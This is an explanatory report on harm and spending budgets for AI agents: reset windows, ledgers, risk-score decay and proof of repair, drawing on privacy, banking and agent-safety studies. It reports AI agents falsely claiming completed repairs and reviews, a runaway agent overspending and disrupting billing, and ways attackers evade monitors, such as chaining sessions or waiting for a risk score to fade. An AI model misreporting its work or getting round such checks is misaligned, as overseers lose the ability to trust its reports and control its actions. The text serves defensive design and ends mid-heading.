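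Unlike an agent's daily reset, W3C's weekly renewal provides a new budget only for new data, because W3C treats each week's ads as a separate database with a fixed budget. An email agent could work similarly if each customer had a lifetime budget. Messages about new customers would draw on new budgets, but the budget for a customer whose details the agent had already exposed would not reset at midnight. W3C's rule still doesn't limit the total privacy loss to one person, because someone who uses the web for a year creates 52 weekly databases, each with its own budget.

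W3C wants the period to be as long as practical. A longer period lets a site have a larger budget at any one time while keeping the average rate of privacy loss low. But a site that uses up its budget early must wait longer for the next one. W3C calls the choice of one week "largely arbitrary" and expects it to let sites spend their budgets without detailed planning.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives a broader defense. An organization that publishes new statistics indefinitely would eventually exhaust any lifetime budget and have to stop, so it must protect a person's data for each day or month separately. Google's reports on people's movements protected each day's data separately, and one of LinkedIn's systems protected each month's. Desfontaines concedes that the total privacy loss then has no hard limit, but the few known attacks on published statistics don't seem to work directly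 against releases of this kind. How far a weak formal guarantee still protects people from real attacks is an open question. An agent operator can't rely on this defense for a leaked customer list, because whoever receives the list can read it without any attack.

W3C also prevents resets from restoring a used budget. When a user clears the browsing history, the browser blocks further measurement that draws on that week, so a site can't get a second allowance. An agent that keeps its ledger only in memory lacks this protection when it restarts.

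### Separate budgets and shared ones

Separate budgets for each site are weaker than their designers had thought. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a site can learn more than its budget permits, even if no sites cooperate, and that the excess can grow in proportion to the number of sites. One reason is that sites influence each other's data. If one shop learns from its statistics how to make better ads, it may win customers from a second shop. The second shop's sales then partly reflect what the first shop learned, but that information does not count against the second shop's budget.

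Their remedy is a global budget that covers all sites together. W3C had already planned one as a backup, and it adopted their method for managing it. Tholoniat and colleagues consider only the global budget a sound privacy guarantee and keep the per-site budgets for practical reasons. W3C replies in effect that a budget large enough for all the sites a person visits is too large to protect much by itself, so the per-site budgets remain the main protection.

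Attackers can also use up a shared budget. In one example from Tholoniat and colleagues, the global budget is 4 and each site's is 0.5. An attacker who owned eight web addresses could exhaust the global budget in one visit by sending the visitor through all of them. Honest sites would then get empty reports about that week's ads. A limit on how fast sites can use the budget would stop this burst but not a slow drain, and a longer window for that limit would give attackers another allowance to exhaust. Tholoniat and colleagues instead limit how many new sites can draw on the budget after each deliberate action by the user, such as a click, and suggest a limit of two or three.

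An agent's budget is open to the same attack. A stranger who tricks the email agent into sending ten risky messages also stops it from sending legitimate ones. A daily window blocks the agent for a day at most, but a lifetime budget blocks it until someone grants clearance. A company that lengthens the window should therefore also limit how much of the budget any one outsider can make the agent use.

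### Bank market risk: a horizon for each kind of position

Banks must hold enough of their own money to absorb losses on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. A bank remains exposed to losses on a position until it sells the position or offsets it with another trade. Under international rules from 1996, banks that used their own risk models calculated possible losses over ten trading days for every kind of position. This assumed that a bank could sell or offset any position within that time.

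In the 2008 financial crisis, banks held complex credit investments that they could not sell for months. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, responded by assigning different horizons to different kinds of risk. Its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) has five:

| Horizon in trading days | Examples of what can lose value |
|---|---|
| 10 | Shares in large companies, major currencies |
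| 20 | Shares in small companies, safer government debt |
| 40 | Safer corporate debt |
| 60 | Riskier corporate debt |
| 120 | Other, less standard kinds of credit |

Banks start with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, calculated over ten days. They then scale it up for anything that takes longer to sell. Let *LH*₁ to *LH*₅ be the five horizons, with *LH*₀ = 0. Let *ES*ⱼ be the ten-day shortfall from only those risks whose horizon is *LH*ⱼ or longer. The total is

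*ES* = √( sum over *j* of *ES*ⱼ² × (*LH*ⱼ − *LH*ⱼ₋₁)/10 )

The bank squares the ten-day shortfall for each group, multiplies each square by the number of extra ten-day periods in that step, adds the results and takes the square root.

Suppose a bank holds shares in large companies and risky corporate bonds. Its ten-day shortfall is $10 million for the whole portfolio and $6 million for the bonds alone. The bonds have a 60-day horizon, so they count in the steps from 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60 days. The squared terms add up to 100 + 36 + 72 + 72 = 280, and the square root is 16.7. The bank must therefore plan for a loss of $16.7 million, compared with $10 million under a single ten-day horizon.

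The square-root formula treats price changes in one period as independent of those in the next, so that gains and losses partly cancel. In a crisis, losses tend to follow losses, and the formula's result can be too low. The fixed horizons are also a simplification. A bank that owns a tenth of a company's bonds will need longer to sell them than a bank that owns a few, and every position takes longer to sell when many banks are selling at once.

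### Which features carry over to an agent's budget

The bank rules set a horizon for each kind of exposure without measuring every position separately. An operator can do the same for each kind of harm an agent causes. The bank formula's square-root scaling doesn't apply, though, because harms don't cancel out. If an agent leaks one file a day, it leaks six times as many files in 60 days as in ten, but the formula would increase the risk only 2.4 times.

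The ICRP's method of dividing a lifetime total into yearly limits works for AI agents only if the number of windows is limited. A company that will tolerate 30 units of permanent harm over an agent's three-year service could allow ten units a year. But the company can also extend the agent's service, replace it with a new version or run a hundred copies, whereas a person has only one career. Unless the added years, new versions and copies all share the 30 units, total harm can exceed 30 units even if every agent stays within its yearly limit.

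Radiation and chemical limits also count exposure per person. An astronaut's dose stays on record whichever spacecraft they received it on. Most agent budgets count harm per agent, so two agents can each stay within their limits while exposing the same customer's details. A record for each customer would show this overlap, but it would be harder to keep and would itself contain sensitive information.

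Safety specialists can safely adjust a chemical's exposure limit without knowing its half-life because they start from the normal working week, which experience has shown to be acceptable for most workers. Hickey and Reist's factor for three 12-hour shifts never falls below about 0.75, so an employer who knows nothing about the half-life can use 0.75. Agents have no schedule known to be acceptable that could serve as a starting point. There is also no limit to how much worse the result of an agent's budget gets as the harm's half-life grows. Under a daily cap, for example, outstanding harm levels off about twelve times higher with a half-life of a year than with one of 30 days.

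AI agents differ most from these fields in how much evidence there is. Researchers have followed survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan since 1950 to learn how radiation affects cancer risk over a lifetime. Toxicologists have measured half-lives in volunteers, and banks have decades of daily prices. Privacy researchers didn't need such records, because they could prove that losses add up. For agents, the only long series is GitGuardian's on leaked keys, and other kinds of harm have few or no measurements. Lavoie's advice to use the stricter rule when less is known therefore applies to most of an agent's harms. A company can start with long windows and shorten the window for each kind of harm once it can tell from its own records when that harm ends.

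## What daily and per-task resets are good for, and what they let through

An agent that uses up a 90-day budget on its first morning may be idle for almost three months, but with a daily reset it can work again the next day. Short windows also make a small cap practical, which limits bursts.

### Stopping a burst

An agent at a global financial services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) publicized it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent's job was to resolve irregularities in the company's accounts. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record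 and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services. It could also write directly to the billing databases, and it disrupted live business transactions.

At that rate the agent spent at least $830 a minute. A spending cap of $500 a day would have stopped it within about 36 seconds, after 150 calls. A cap of $15,000 a month allows the same average spending but would have let the agent run for up to 18 minutes and make 4,500 calls.

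A cap of $500 a month would have stopped the agent just as quickly as $500 a day, because the size of the cap, not the length of the window, limits a single burst. The short window helps by making a small cap workable. An agent that normally needs a few hundred dollars a day can do its job on $500 a day, but on $500 a month it would be idle after the first day or two.

A reset doesn't fix the cause of the burst. If the corrupted value is still there the next morning, the agent can waste another $500, and $15,000 by the end of the month. A daily cap therefore gives people until the next reset to find the fault before the agent can waste more.

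Churchill argues that the limit must apply before each paid action, since a spending alert arrives after the money is spent. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer whose charges passed both the $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap overnight. An attacker had found a key in a published project and sent more than 60,000 requests. No AI agent caused this, but the length of a window makes no difference if requests still go through after the budget runs out.

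Overruns like the accounting agent's have happened in many independently built systems. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 across 21 software projects for building agents. In a typical retry loop, each attempt costs a few cents, but the total can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan found the cases by searching public problem reports for overruns, so the catalog can't show how common they are.

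### A separate budget for each task

Some vendors recommend a window even shorter than a day. *Per-Task Budgeting for AI Agents*, an article by ATXP, which sells prepaid accounts for agents, argues that monthly caps are the wrong model because agents fail in bursts. A monthly cap puts the whole month's money at risk, while a per-task cap limits the loss to that task's budget. ATXP suggests, for example, $0.20 for a research task and $75 for a purchase.

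ATXP also points out that per-task budgets require someone to estimate each task's cost in advance, and that they prevent a runaway task from using up money meant for other tasks. Per-task records are clearer too, because a monthly total can look normal when three tasks cost ten times what they should have and others cost less than expected.

Clear records are just as useful for tracing harm. If each risky message has a task number, the company can see which request led to a leak, who made it and who should deal with the leak. But this only requires the ledger to record the task beside each charge, and the charge can stay there after the task ends.

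ATXP's worst-case comparison is less convincing because it sets one task against a whole month. An agent that does 5,000 research tasks in a month at $0.20 each can spend $1,000 without exceeding a limit. ATXP also says that an overrun can continue for up to 29 days under a monthly cap, and that such a cap would have allowed all of a reported 2.3 million calls in one weekend. A cap that blocks further calls takes effect as soon as the money runs out, so it would have allowed all the calls only if it was large enough to pay for them. The 2.3 million figure comes from unnamed "developer community reports".

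A loop may also run across tasks. If the software restarts a failed task as a new one, every attempt gets a full budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) prevents this by making retries draw on the budget of the agent that delegated the work, and proves that total use then stays within the original budget, however many retries there are.

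ATXP tells customers not to refill a budget automatically after an overrun, because a task that goes 500% over a generous estimate probably has a bug. That is good advice, but it conflicts with ATXP's rule that the next task gets a fresh budget, since the next task may have the same bug.

### Staff routines and idle agents

Daily and monthly windows fit the way people work. A manager who starts at nine can read yesterday's charges before the agent has used much of today's budget, and an accountant can compare a month's ledger with the month's invoice. With a rolling window, the total changes all day, so there is no obvious time to check it. But a company can still review charges every morning while keeping each one in the ledger for 90 days, so this convenience supports frequent reviews more than frequent resets.

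The risk of idleness is harder to dismiss. If the email agent has to stop for 89 days after one bad morning, its users may send the same messages by hand, or ask the company to raise the cap or turn the budget off. The wait protects nobody if the harm from that morning ended within hours. If the agent leaked medical details, the wait keeps the total harm from growing, but it also stops the agent from doing useful work.

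### How Mohammadi's simulation works

Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents gives the most direct evidence on this trade-off. In each of the trading day's 1,000 steps, an agent ordinarily has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, which gives about 24 purchases a day across all fifty agents. For 50 steps after the supplier's price jump, the chance rises to 5%, which adds about 125 purchases. A typical purchase costs around $15,000, and the company recovers on average 75% of the money through refunds and cancellations.

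These settings explain why losses under separate checks averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. The company made about 149 purchases averaging roughly $16,000, and each lost a quarter of its value, for a total loss of about $600,000. The loss grows in proportion to the number of agents, so it reached 48 times the tolerance with a thousand agents.

The shared ledger charges 52% of the price for each purchase, which is more than the company loses on 95% of purchases. By the time the charges add up to $250,000, the agents have bought about $480,000 worth of goods and the expected loss is $120,000, so the budget's average result was only 48% of the tolerance. No run went over, but 300 runs are too few to rule out a true overrun rate of up to 1.3%.

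Under the shared budget, all the routine purchases proposed before the price jump went through, but only 14% of those proposed during it did. Once the budget was used up, even routine purchases had to wait for the next window. Doubling the budget let more of them through, but up to a third of runs then exceeded the tolerance.

### How its budgets performed over time

Mohammadi also tested a harmful campaign spread over three windows. When the budget reset in each window, 72% of the campaign got through. Waiting for the next budget was enough to get this much through, much as an attacker can wait for a risk score to fade.

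As a remedy, Mohammadi tried one ledger for the whole period, capped at 1.5 times the tolerance, and found it to be "an outage or a no-op", meaning that it either shut the agents down or restricted nothing. This may be because routine purchases use about 85% of the budget in each window, so over three windows their charges reach 2.55 times the tolerance. A cap of 1.5 would run out during the second window. A cap of three would cover the routine work, but it would allow as much in total as three separate budgets and so do little to stop the campaign.

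The long ledger might do better if the company corrected each charge once it knew how much money had come back. The average charge would fall from 52% of the price to 25%. Three windows of routine purchases would then use about 1.2 times the tolerance. That fits under a cap of 1.5 times the tolerance and leaves little room for a campaign. Mohammadi's simulation has no refunds to the ledger, so it couldn't show this effect.

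Another alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance. With no delay in observing losses, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance, because the purchase that pushed losses past it had already gone through. With a 50-step delay, the loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, barely better than 2.4 times without a breaker, because the rush to buy lasts only 50 steps and the breaker misses nearly all of it. A company that takes ten weeks to find leaks therefore can't rely on a breaker to stop a burst that lasts an afternoon.

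In Mohammadi's simulation, agents left idle after a burst used up the budget could return to work without a reset. An outside authority could approve up to 50 further actions in each window, which restored 93% of normal work and added $75,000 of exposure. The approved actions went into a separate account, so every earlier charge stayed in the ledger and the ordinary cap didn't change. A company using this method would need someone to make up to 50 decisions a day, and the simulation doesn't test whether a tired reviewer would make them well.

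Smaller budgets inside the shared one also kept agents working. In one test, a group of agents went rogue and used up the shared budget, and an innocent group completed 48% of its usual work. When Mohammadi limited the rogue group to 60% of the budget, the innocent group completed 89%. An attacker could move $459,000 by splitting a transfer, but a 5% cap on each agent reduced that to $200,000. The overall limit held even when 40 agents worked together against it.

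All these results define failure in a way that favors resets. Mohammadi counts an overrun only when unapproved losses exceed the tolerance within a single window, so Monday's losses don't count on Tuesday. If the agents filled the budget on three days in a row, the expected loss would be 1.44 times the tolerance, even though no single day would exceed it. When harm lasts, the tolerance should be compared with all losses still outstanding, which the worst-case formula for a window gives.

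### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi recommends erring on the side of charges that are too high, because staff can see that an agent has stopped and correct the charge, while charges that are too low lead to hidden overruns. High charges do stop useful work. At four times the proper charge, the agents completed only 5% of the work they proposed, measured by value.

Charging every purchase at its full price is safe but wasteful. When some purchases were refundable and others final, charges based on the type of purchase allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on total price. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike. The gain also depends on accurate labels. When attackers passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Mohammadi's design therefore takes the label from the tool and the service it calls, never from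 the agent, and gives anything it can't identify the highest charge that might apply.

A sudden drop in recovery is harder to handle. When the price jump also cut the recovered share from 75% to 25%, most runs went over the tolerance. Raising the charges once the drop was detected helped only if detection was almost instant. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than no detector. A shorter or longer window wouldn't have helped, because the whole burst fell within one window.

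Mohammadi presents the work as a feasibility study. The missing refunds make the budget look more obstructive than it would be in practice. But the budget also looks safer than it would be, because its charges come from the same loss figures that drive the simulation, and a real company would have to estimate those figures. The study also leaves open whether the loss that 95% of purchases stay below is the right basis for a charge, and whether a shared ledger would stay available when the computers that hold it lose contact with each other.

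### Resets that nobody chose

The budgets in the simulation reset on a schedule. A real agent's ledger may also return to zero because of how engineers built the software, and the company may not know.

In the simplest case, a restart resets the budget. If the email agent keeps its ledger in memory and its software crashes six times in a day, it gets seven budgets and can send 70 risky messages. A runaway loop can exhaust the computer's memory and cause the crash, so the ledger may disappear just when the company needs it.

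A new session, such as a new conversation, often has the same effect. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, writes that "AI agent security still resets to zero every session." An attacker can use one session to list a company's files, another to read a settings file, a third to summarize the passwords in it and a fourth to send out the summary as a report. Each request looks like ordinary work if each session is checked separately. A budget that resets every session has the same gap, because the charges for the four steps are never added together.

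Upgrading an agent to a new model version can also clear the ledger, if the company gives the upgraded agent a new account. The new version may well be more careful, which is a reason to expect fewer charges from now on, but that doesn't change the harm the previous version already caused.

Companies also add agents, and agents can start other agents as helpers. If each agent has a budget of ten risky messages, one agent with four helpers can send 50 in total. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the budget of the agent that started them. In 50 trials with a team of three research agents, the budgets always stayed within this limit. In one trial, though, an agent allowed 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software checks usage between actions, so a single large action can exceed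 the allowance.

Helpers that share one budget can overspend it when they check it at the same time. If the ledger has room for one more message and two helpers check it at once, both see room and both send. Khan found this kind of race in 11 of the catalog's incidents. In a test that reproduced it, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when the software let only one helper at a time check and update the total.

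The least visible of these resets comes from a lost reply. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers who share permission for two payments, one each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the confirmation never arrives. After a while the software assumes that A has failed and returns A's permission to the common budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers make three payments with permission for two, even though each step looked correct when it happened.

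The timeout in this example works as a very short window, since the charge disappears only because time has passed. Zhu and Wang instead keep an uncertain action in the ledger until there is proof of what happened. If the payment went through, the charge stands. If the receiving system can prove that it didn't and that the old request can no longer take effect, the unit becomes available again. If nobody can ever find out, the unit never becomes available again. In tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, spending never exceeded the original budget. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid.

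### Whose account to charge

Most of these accidents happen because the ledger is tied to something temporary, such as a running program, a session or an agent's account, while the harm is tied to something that lasts. Mohammadi's design charges the *principal*, whoever or whatever the agent acts for, an idea taken from operating systems that charge computing time to a customer instead of to each program the customer runs. Every action counts against the agent, the group of agents it works in and the company that owns them all, and it goes ahead only if all three have room in their budgets.

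Restarting or upgrading an agent doesn't change which company owns it, so a ledger in the company's name keeps its entries if it is stored where the agent can't alter it. The same is true of a ledger attached to the system or person that the action affects. If the limit is ten risky changes to the customer database, every such change counts toward it, no matter which agent makes the change or how often that agent restarts.

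| Event | Ledger in the agent's memory | Ledger under the agent's account | Ledger under the owner | Ledger under the affected system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software restarts | Starts at zero | Keeps its charges | Keeps its charges | Keeps its charges |
| A new session begins | Starts at zero | Keeps its charges | Keeps its charges | Keeps its charges |
| An upgraded agent gets a new account | Starts at zero | Starts at zero | Keeps its charges | Keeps its charges |
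| The owner adds a second agent | Separate budget | Separate budget | Shared budget | Shared budget |
| Another company's agent uses the same system | Separate budget | Separate budget | Separate budget | Shared budget |

The owner's ledger is usually easier to keep, because the company already knows which agents it runs. But one faulty agent can use up the budget for all the others, so the ledger needs smaller budgets inside it, like the one that protected the innocent group in Mohammadi's test. It also misses harm from outside the company, so if a supplier's agent and the company's own agent both send out details of the same customer, each owner's ledger shows only part of the exposure.

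A ledger for the affected system can show both halves if whoever runs the system keeps the ledger. It suits deletions and outages, where the software can identify which database or service an action will affect. Messages are harder because a leaked diagnosis harms the patient, who may be neither the sender nor the recipient. The software must therefore identify whose details a message contains before it can charge the right account. A message with a thousand customers' details needs a thousand entries.

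To check whether its ledger has been resetting unnoticed, a company can add up the charges for every action its agents logged in one window, across all sessions, versions and accounts, and compare the total with the cap. If the email agents' log shows 70 risky messages in a day and the cap is ten, either someone approved the other 60 or the ledger reset during the day.

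## Whether time, repair or human approval should free up the budget

A ledger that survives restarts and upgrades still needs a rule for removing charges. Without such a rule, the budget lasts the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent eventually uses it up and stops for good. A company can let charges expire with time, remove them once there is proof that the harm has been repaired, or remove them when a person approves.

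Suppose that of the email agent's ten messages on Monday, four contained door codes that expired that evening, three quoted wrong prices that the customers later saw corrected, and three disclosed a diagnosis. The table compares the harm remaining after 30 days with the ledger under two of these rules.

| Messages | Harm remaining | Ledger, 24-hour expiry | Ledger, proof of repair only |
|---|---|---|---|
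| 4 door codes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 wrong prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 diagnoses | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 7 |

A time limit stops counting the diagnoses too early, while a strict repair rule counts the door codes forever because nobody repaired them. If a person decides, the total can be anything from zero to ten, depending on what that person knows. The correct total is three, and the company can reach it only by choosing each harm's release rule according to how that harm ends.

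### Harm and suspicion

A ledger may also record things other than harm, such as signs that somebody has taken control of the agent. If a filter stops the email agent as it tries to send the whole customer list to an unknown address, the attempt does no harm, but it suggests that the agent is following instructions somebody planted. An agent that sends a diagnosis to the wrong person because of a typing error in the customer's record has done serious harm, but there is little reason to think anyone has taken control of it.

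A charge for harm should shrink as the harm ends, but a charge for suspicion should shrink only as it becomes less likely that the agent is compromised. A week without suspicious activity is somewhat reassuring if the alarm was probably false, but it does little to rule out an attacker who can wait a week.

Wu and colleagues distinguish an action's impact from the agent's risk score in their defense for agents that run unattended through many rounds of work. An authorized deletion may get extra review because its impact is high, but it does not raise the risk score, since a legitimate task can have a high impact. A separate counter records irreversible actions that break the operator's rules or come with evidence of an attack. This counter never falls during a run, even if the software restores the agent's memory from an earlier copy, and the agent stops when the counter reaches a limit *B*.

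With a limit of *B* and at most *m* irreversible actions between checks of the counter, the agent can take at most *B* + *m* − 1 irreversible actions that break the rules, however long it runs. For example, a limit of three with at most two actions between checks allows no more than four. This guarantee covers only actions that can be identified as unauthorized from the written rules. Defending against the rest depends on another AI model detecting them.

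### How a fading risk score lifts a block

The risk score decides what the agent may attempt next. After each round, the software multiplies the old score by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, compares the result with any new evidence, and keeps the larger number:

new score = max(new evidence, γ × old score)

A risky task stays blocked while the score is at or above a threshold θ (theta). Suppose evidence raises the score to ρ (rho) and nothing suspicious follows. Wu and colleagues prove that the block lifts after

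floor(log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)) + 1

quiet rounds. With a score of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, the first logarithm divided by the second is 1.32, so the block lifts after two rounds. The score falls from 0.8 to 0.56, which is still above the threshold, and then to 0.39.

A factor of 0.7 gives a half-life of log(2)/log(1/0.7), or about 1.9 rounds. If each round takes five minutes, the agent can try the blocked task ten minutes after the alarm.

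The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so an attacker has to wait no longer in a run of a thousand rounds than in a run of ten. Slower fading only makes the wait longer. A factor of 0.9 would keep the block for five rounds and a factor of 0.99 for 47. For weaker evidence, fading may work no better than erasing the score every round. With a factor of 0.7, any score below 0.71 falls under the threshold after one quiet round.

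Wu and colleagues' remedy is to stop the fading once the software detects a violation of one of the system's own rules, such as a change to a stored record. γ is then 1 for the rest of the run. A high score alone doesn't have this effect, so even strong evidence still fades without such a violation.

### The test on 200 tasks

Wu and colleagues compared the scoring rules by running the same 200 tasks under each. Every run had ten rounds. One piece of evidence set the score to 0.8. After one, two or four quiet rounds, the agent received a task that the block should have stopped. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out that task anyway.

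| Scoring rule | After 1 quiet round | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score erased every round | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Score fades by a factor of 0.7 | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Score never fades | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump from 0% to 97% occurs exactly where the formula predicts. In matching runs without the evidence, the agent completed the same task 95.5% to 97.5% of the time under every rule, so the score that never fades did not reduce completion when there was no alarm.

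The test does more to confirm the arithmetic than to measure the risk, because Wu and colleagues chose both the strength of the evidence and the length of the wait. They also used only one set of models and one random seed. How often real attackers wait is unknown, but waiting takes little effort and requires only a rough idea of how fast the score fades.

A score that never fades can keep an agent from finishing its work once something has set it off. In another test, the attacker's only aim was to trigger the block. None of those runs completed all its tasks under the full defense, while 91% to 100% did under the five simpler setups, none of which had a permanent block. All runs with no attacker finished under the full defense. The blocked runs also recorded none of the forced halts that are meant to bring in an operator, so the agent could have stayed restricted without anyone knowing.

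Wu and colleagues therefore call for "explicit, authenticated and scope-specific clearance" instead of lifting a block once enough time has passed. The software would have to verify who cleared the block, and each clearance would lift only the block specified in it. The researchers did not build or test this step.

### FinHarness and its factor of 0.7

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for agents that handle financial requests. It uses the same scoring rule, but three structural signals, such as a customer citing an approval code that doesn't exist, stop the score from fading for the rest of the session. Suspicion from any other signal fades by a factor of 0.7 at each turn of the conversation.

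The labels that the software passes to the agent explain the choice of 0.7. A score of 0.5 or more counts as unsafe, 0.25 to 0.5 as uncertain, and 0.1 or less as safe. Scores between 0.1 and 0.25 get no label. The weak signals that Jia and colleagues had in mind, such as pressure to close a deal quickly, score at most 0.30. After one quiet turn that becomes 0.21, which is too low for a warning but still too high for the safe label. The score counts as safe only after four quiet turns.

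This is a sensible way to treat a signal that is usually innocent, but the factor need not be 0.7. Any factor from about 0.34 to 0.83 would move a score of 0.30 into the unlabeled band after one turn. Every reported run used 0.7, so we can't tell from the results whether another value would work better. In those runs, the defense cut successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0% and reduced approval of legitimate requests only from 41.1% to 39.3%.

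The factor also applies to some strong signals. Coercive language scores 0.85 but isn't one of the three structural signals, so under Wu and colleagues' formula its score drops below the unsafe level after two quiet turns. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement on the general design isn't independent support for it.

Even the structural signals last only for a session, so a company that adopts this design should store them under the owner's or customer's account.

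### Renewal by a person

Under Sahoo's proposal, when a military agent has used up its budget, only its commander can authorize more. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can see where a series of small steps is heading before the budget runs out.

The proposal covers who may renew the budget but not what that person must check first. A commander who renews it may be confirming that the earlier harm is over or accepting more harm on top of it. These two decisions should change the ledger differently. If the email agent has a cap of ten messages and a manager resets the ledger five times without checking, harm from 60 messages may be outstanding while the ledger never shows more than ten.

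A manager who knowingly accepts more risk should therefore grant an extra allowance without deleting the old charges, as in Mohammadi's simulation. The extra allowance should expire if the agent doesn't use it within about a day, because the manager approved it for the situation at the time.

Sahoo warns that the system may require more decisions than commanders can handle, and that an enemy can deliberately trigger the limits to stop the agents. Varying the exact thresholds within an approved range makes this kind of attack harder, but a company that relies on human renewal still needs someone available to decide.

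### What clearance should require

A person who clears a charge needs proof that the harm has been repaired, and what counts as proof depends on the harm. Deleting a leaked key, for example, may not disable it immediately. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten Google keys and kept sending requests with them. They worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google stated in its console that a deleted key could no longer be used. Google at first declined to fix this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as an urgent bug.

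One failed request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working either, because the deletion reaches some of Google's servers before others. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In the second trial, a single check at that point would have had a 95% chance of failing even though the key still worked. Leon advises treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for use of the key during that time. Other Google credentials stopped working within about a minute or a few seconds, so the waiting time depends on the kind of credential.

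The table sets a minimum standard for each kind of harm.

| Harm | What should clear the charge | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Monitoring shows normal service for an agreed period | A message that the service has restarted |
| Deleted data | A restored copy opens, and its record counts and latest entries match those before the deletion | A backup exists |
| Leaked key | Repeated requests with the key fail until the longest known delay has passed | The key has disappeared from the console or the public file |
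| Copied personal data | The data has lost its value, as when a bank replaces a card | The recipient promises to delete it |
| Message with a mistake | The recipient confirms reading the correction and has not acted on the mistake | The agent sent a correction |
| Message disclosing a secret | Proof that the message was removed before anyone opened it | A request to ignore the message |
| Mistaken payment | The money is back in the account | The agent or the seller reports a refund |
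| Unwanted contract | The supplier confirms the end date, and that date has passed | The agent sent a cancellation |
| Evidence of compromise | Someone has found and removed the cause, and the agent has restarted from a state known to be clean | Nothing suspicious has happened since |

Many repairs fix only part of the harm, and these should clear only part of the charge. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, the software worked again but the recent bookings were still missing. A company in that position could clear the charge for the outage and keep the one for the missing data. Replacing a key likewise clears only one of its two charges. The charge for copied data stays until someone has checked the access records for the whole period.

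For payments, Mohammadi proposes settlement receipts as the test because they show how much money came back. If the agent loses $1,000 and recovers $700, the charge should fall to $300.

Sahoo's drone example shows how to clear suspicion. After false sensor data misled some of the drones, the commander reset the conclusions one of them had drawn from it. The drone rebuilt them from verified sources, and the system flagged the bad source for the others. This removed the cause of the suspicion, which waiting would not have done. But a reset doesn't repair damage a misled agent has already done, so the part of the budget used up by harm must be cleared separately.

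A repair can also do new damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an action meant to offset an earlier one can fail, and that restoring an agent's earlier state does not undo requests already sent to outside services. After such a restore, the agent may send a slightly different version of an old request, which the service treats as new. If the request was for a refund, the customer gets the money twice. A repair should therefore count against the budget like any other action.

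### False proof of repair

The easiest way to check that harm has been repaired is to ask the agent that caused it, but its answer is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one, an airline agent reported a $686 refund that the database had no record of. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and they wrongly reported success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures.

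The figure was only 3% in telecom cases, where a simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was gone. This suggests that a second party with direct access to the facts prevents most false reports, though Advani notes that one such setting can't prove the cause.

Having another AI model read the conversation was not a good substitute. Advani tested five models as judges with several sets of instructions. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge identified the real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages tended to mislead the judges. A simple statistical classifier trained on known cases reached 83%. That is good enough to select reports for checking, but not to clear a charge.

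The problem also occurs in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database with missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command that should have created a table. The agent had changed the code, so a reviewer who checked only for a code change would have accepted the repair.

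Agents' reports of completed reviews are unreliable too, which matters if the company asks an agent to confirm that a repair covered everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

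Stopping an agent may make its reports less accurate. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, although the step was just as unfinished as before. An agent that has used up its budget is in a similar position if the company blocks its tools and gives the repair to another team.

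Proof of repair should therefore come from the system that was harmed. A script can check that the old key no longer works, count the restored records or look for the refund in the bank account. An AI model can also run these checks, provided it examines the system directly and has no part in the agent's work. If the check can't reach a clear answer, the charge should stay.

### Approval by habit

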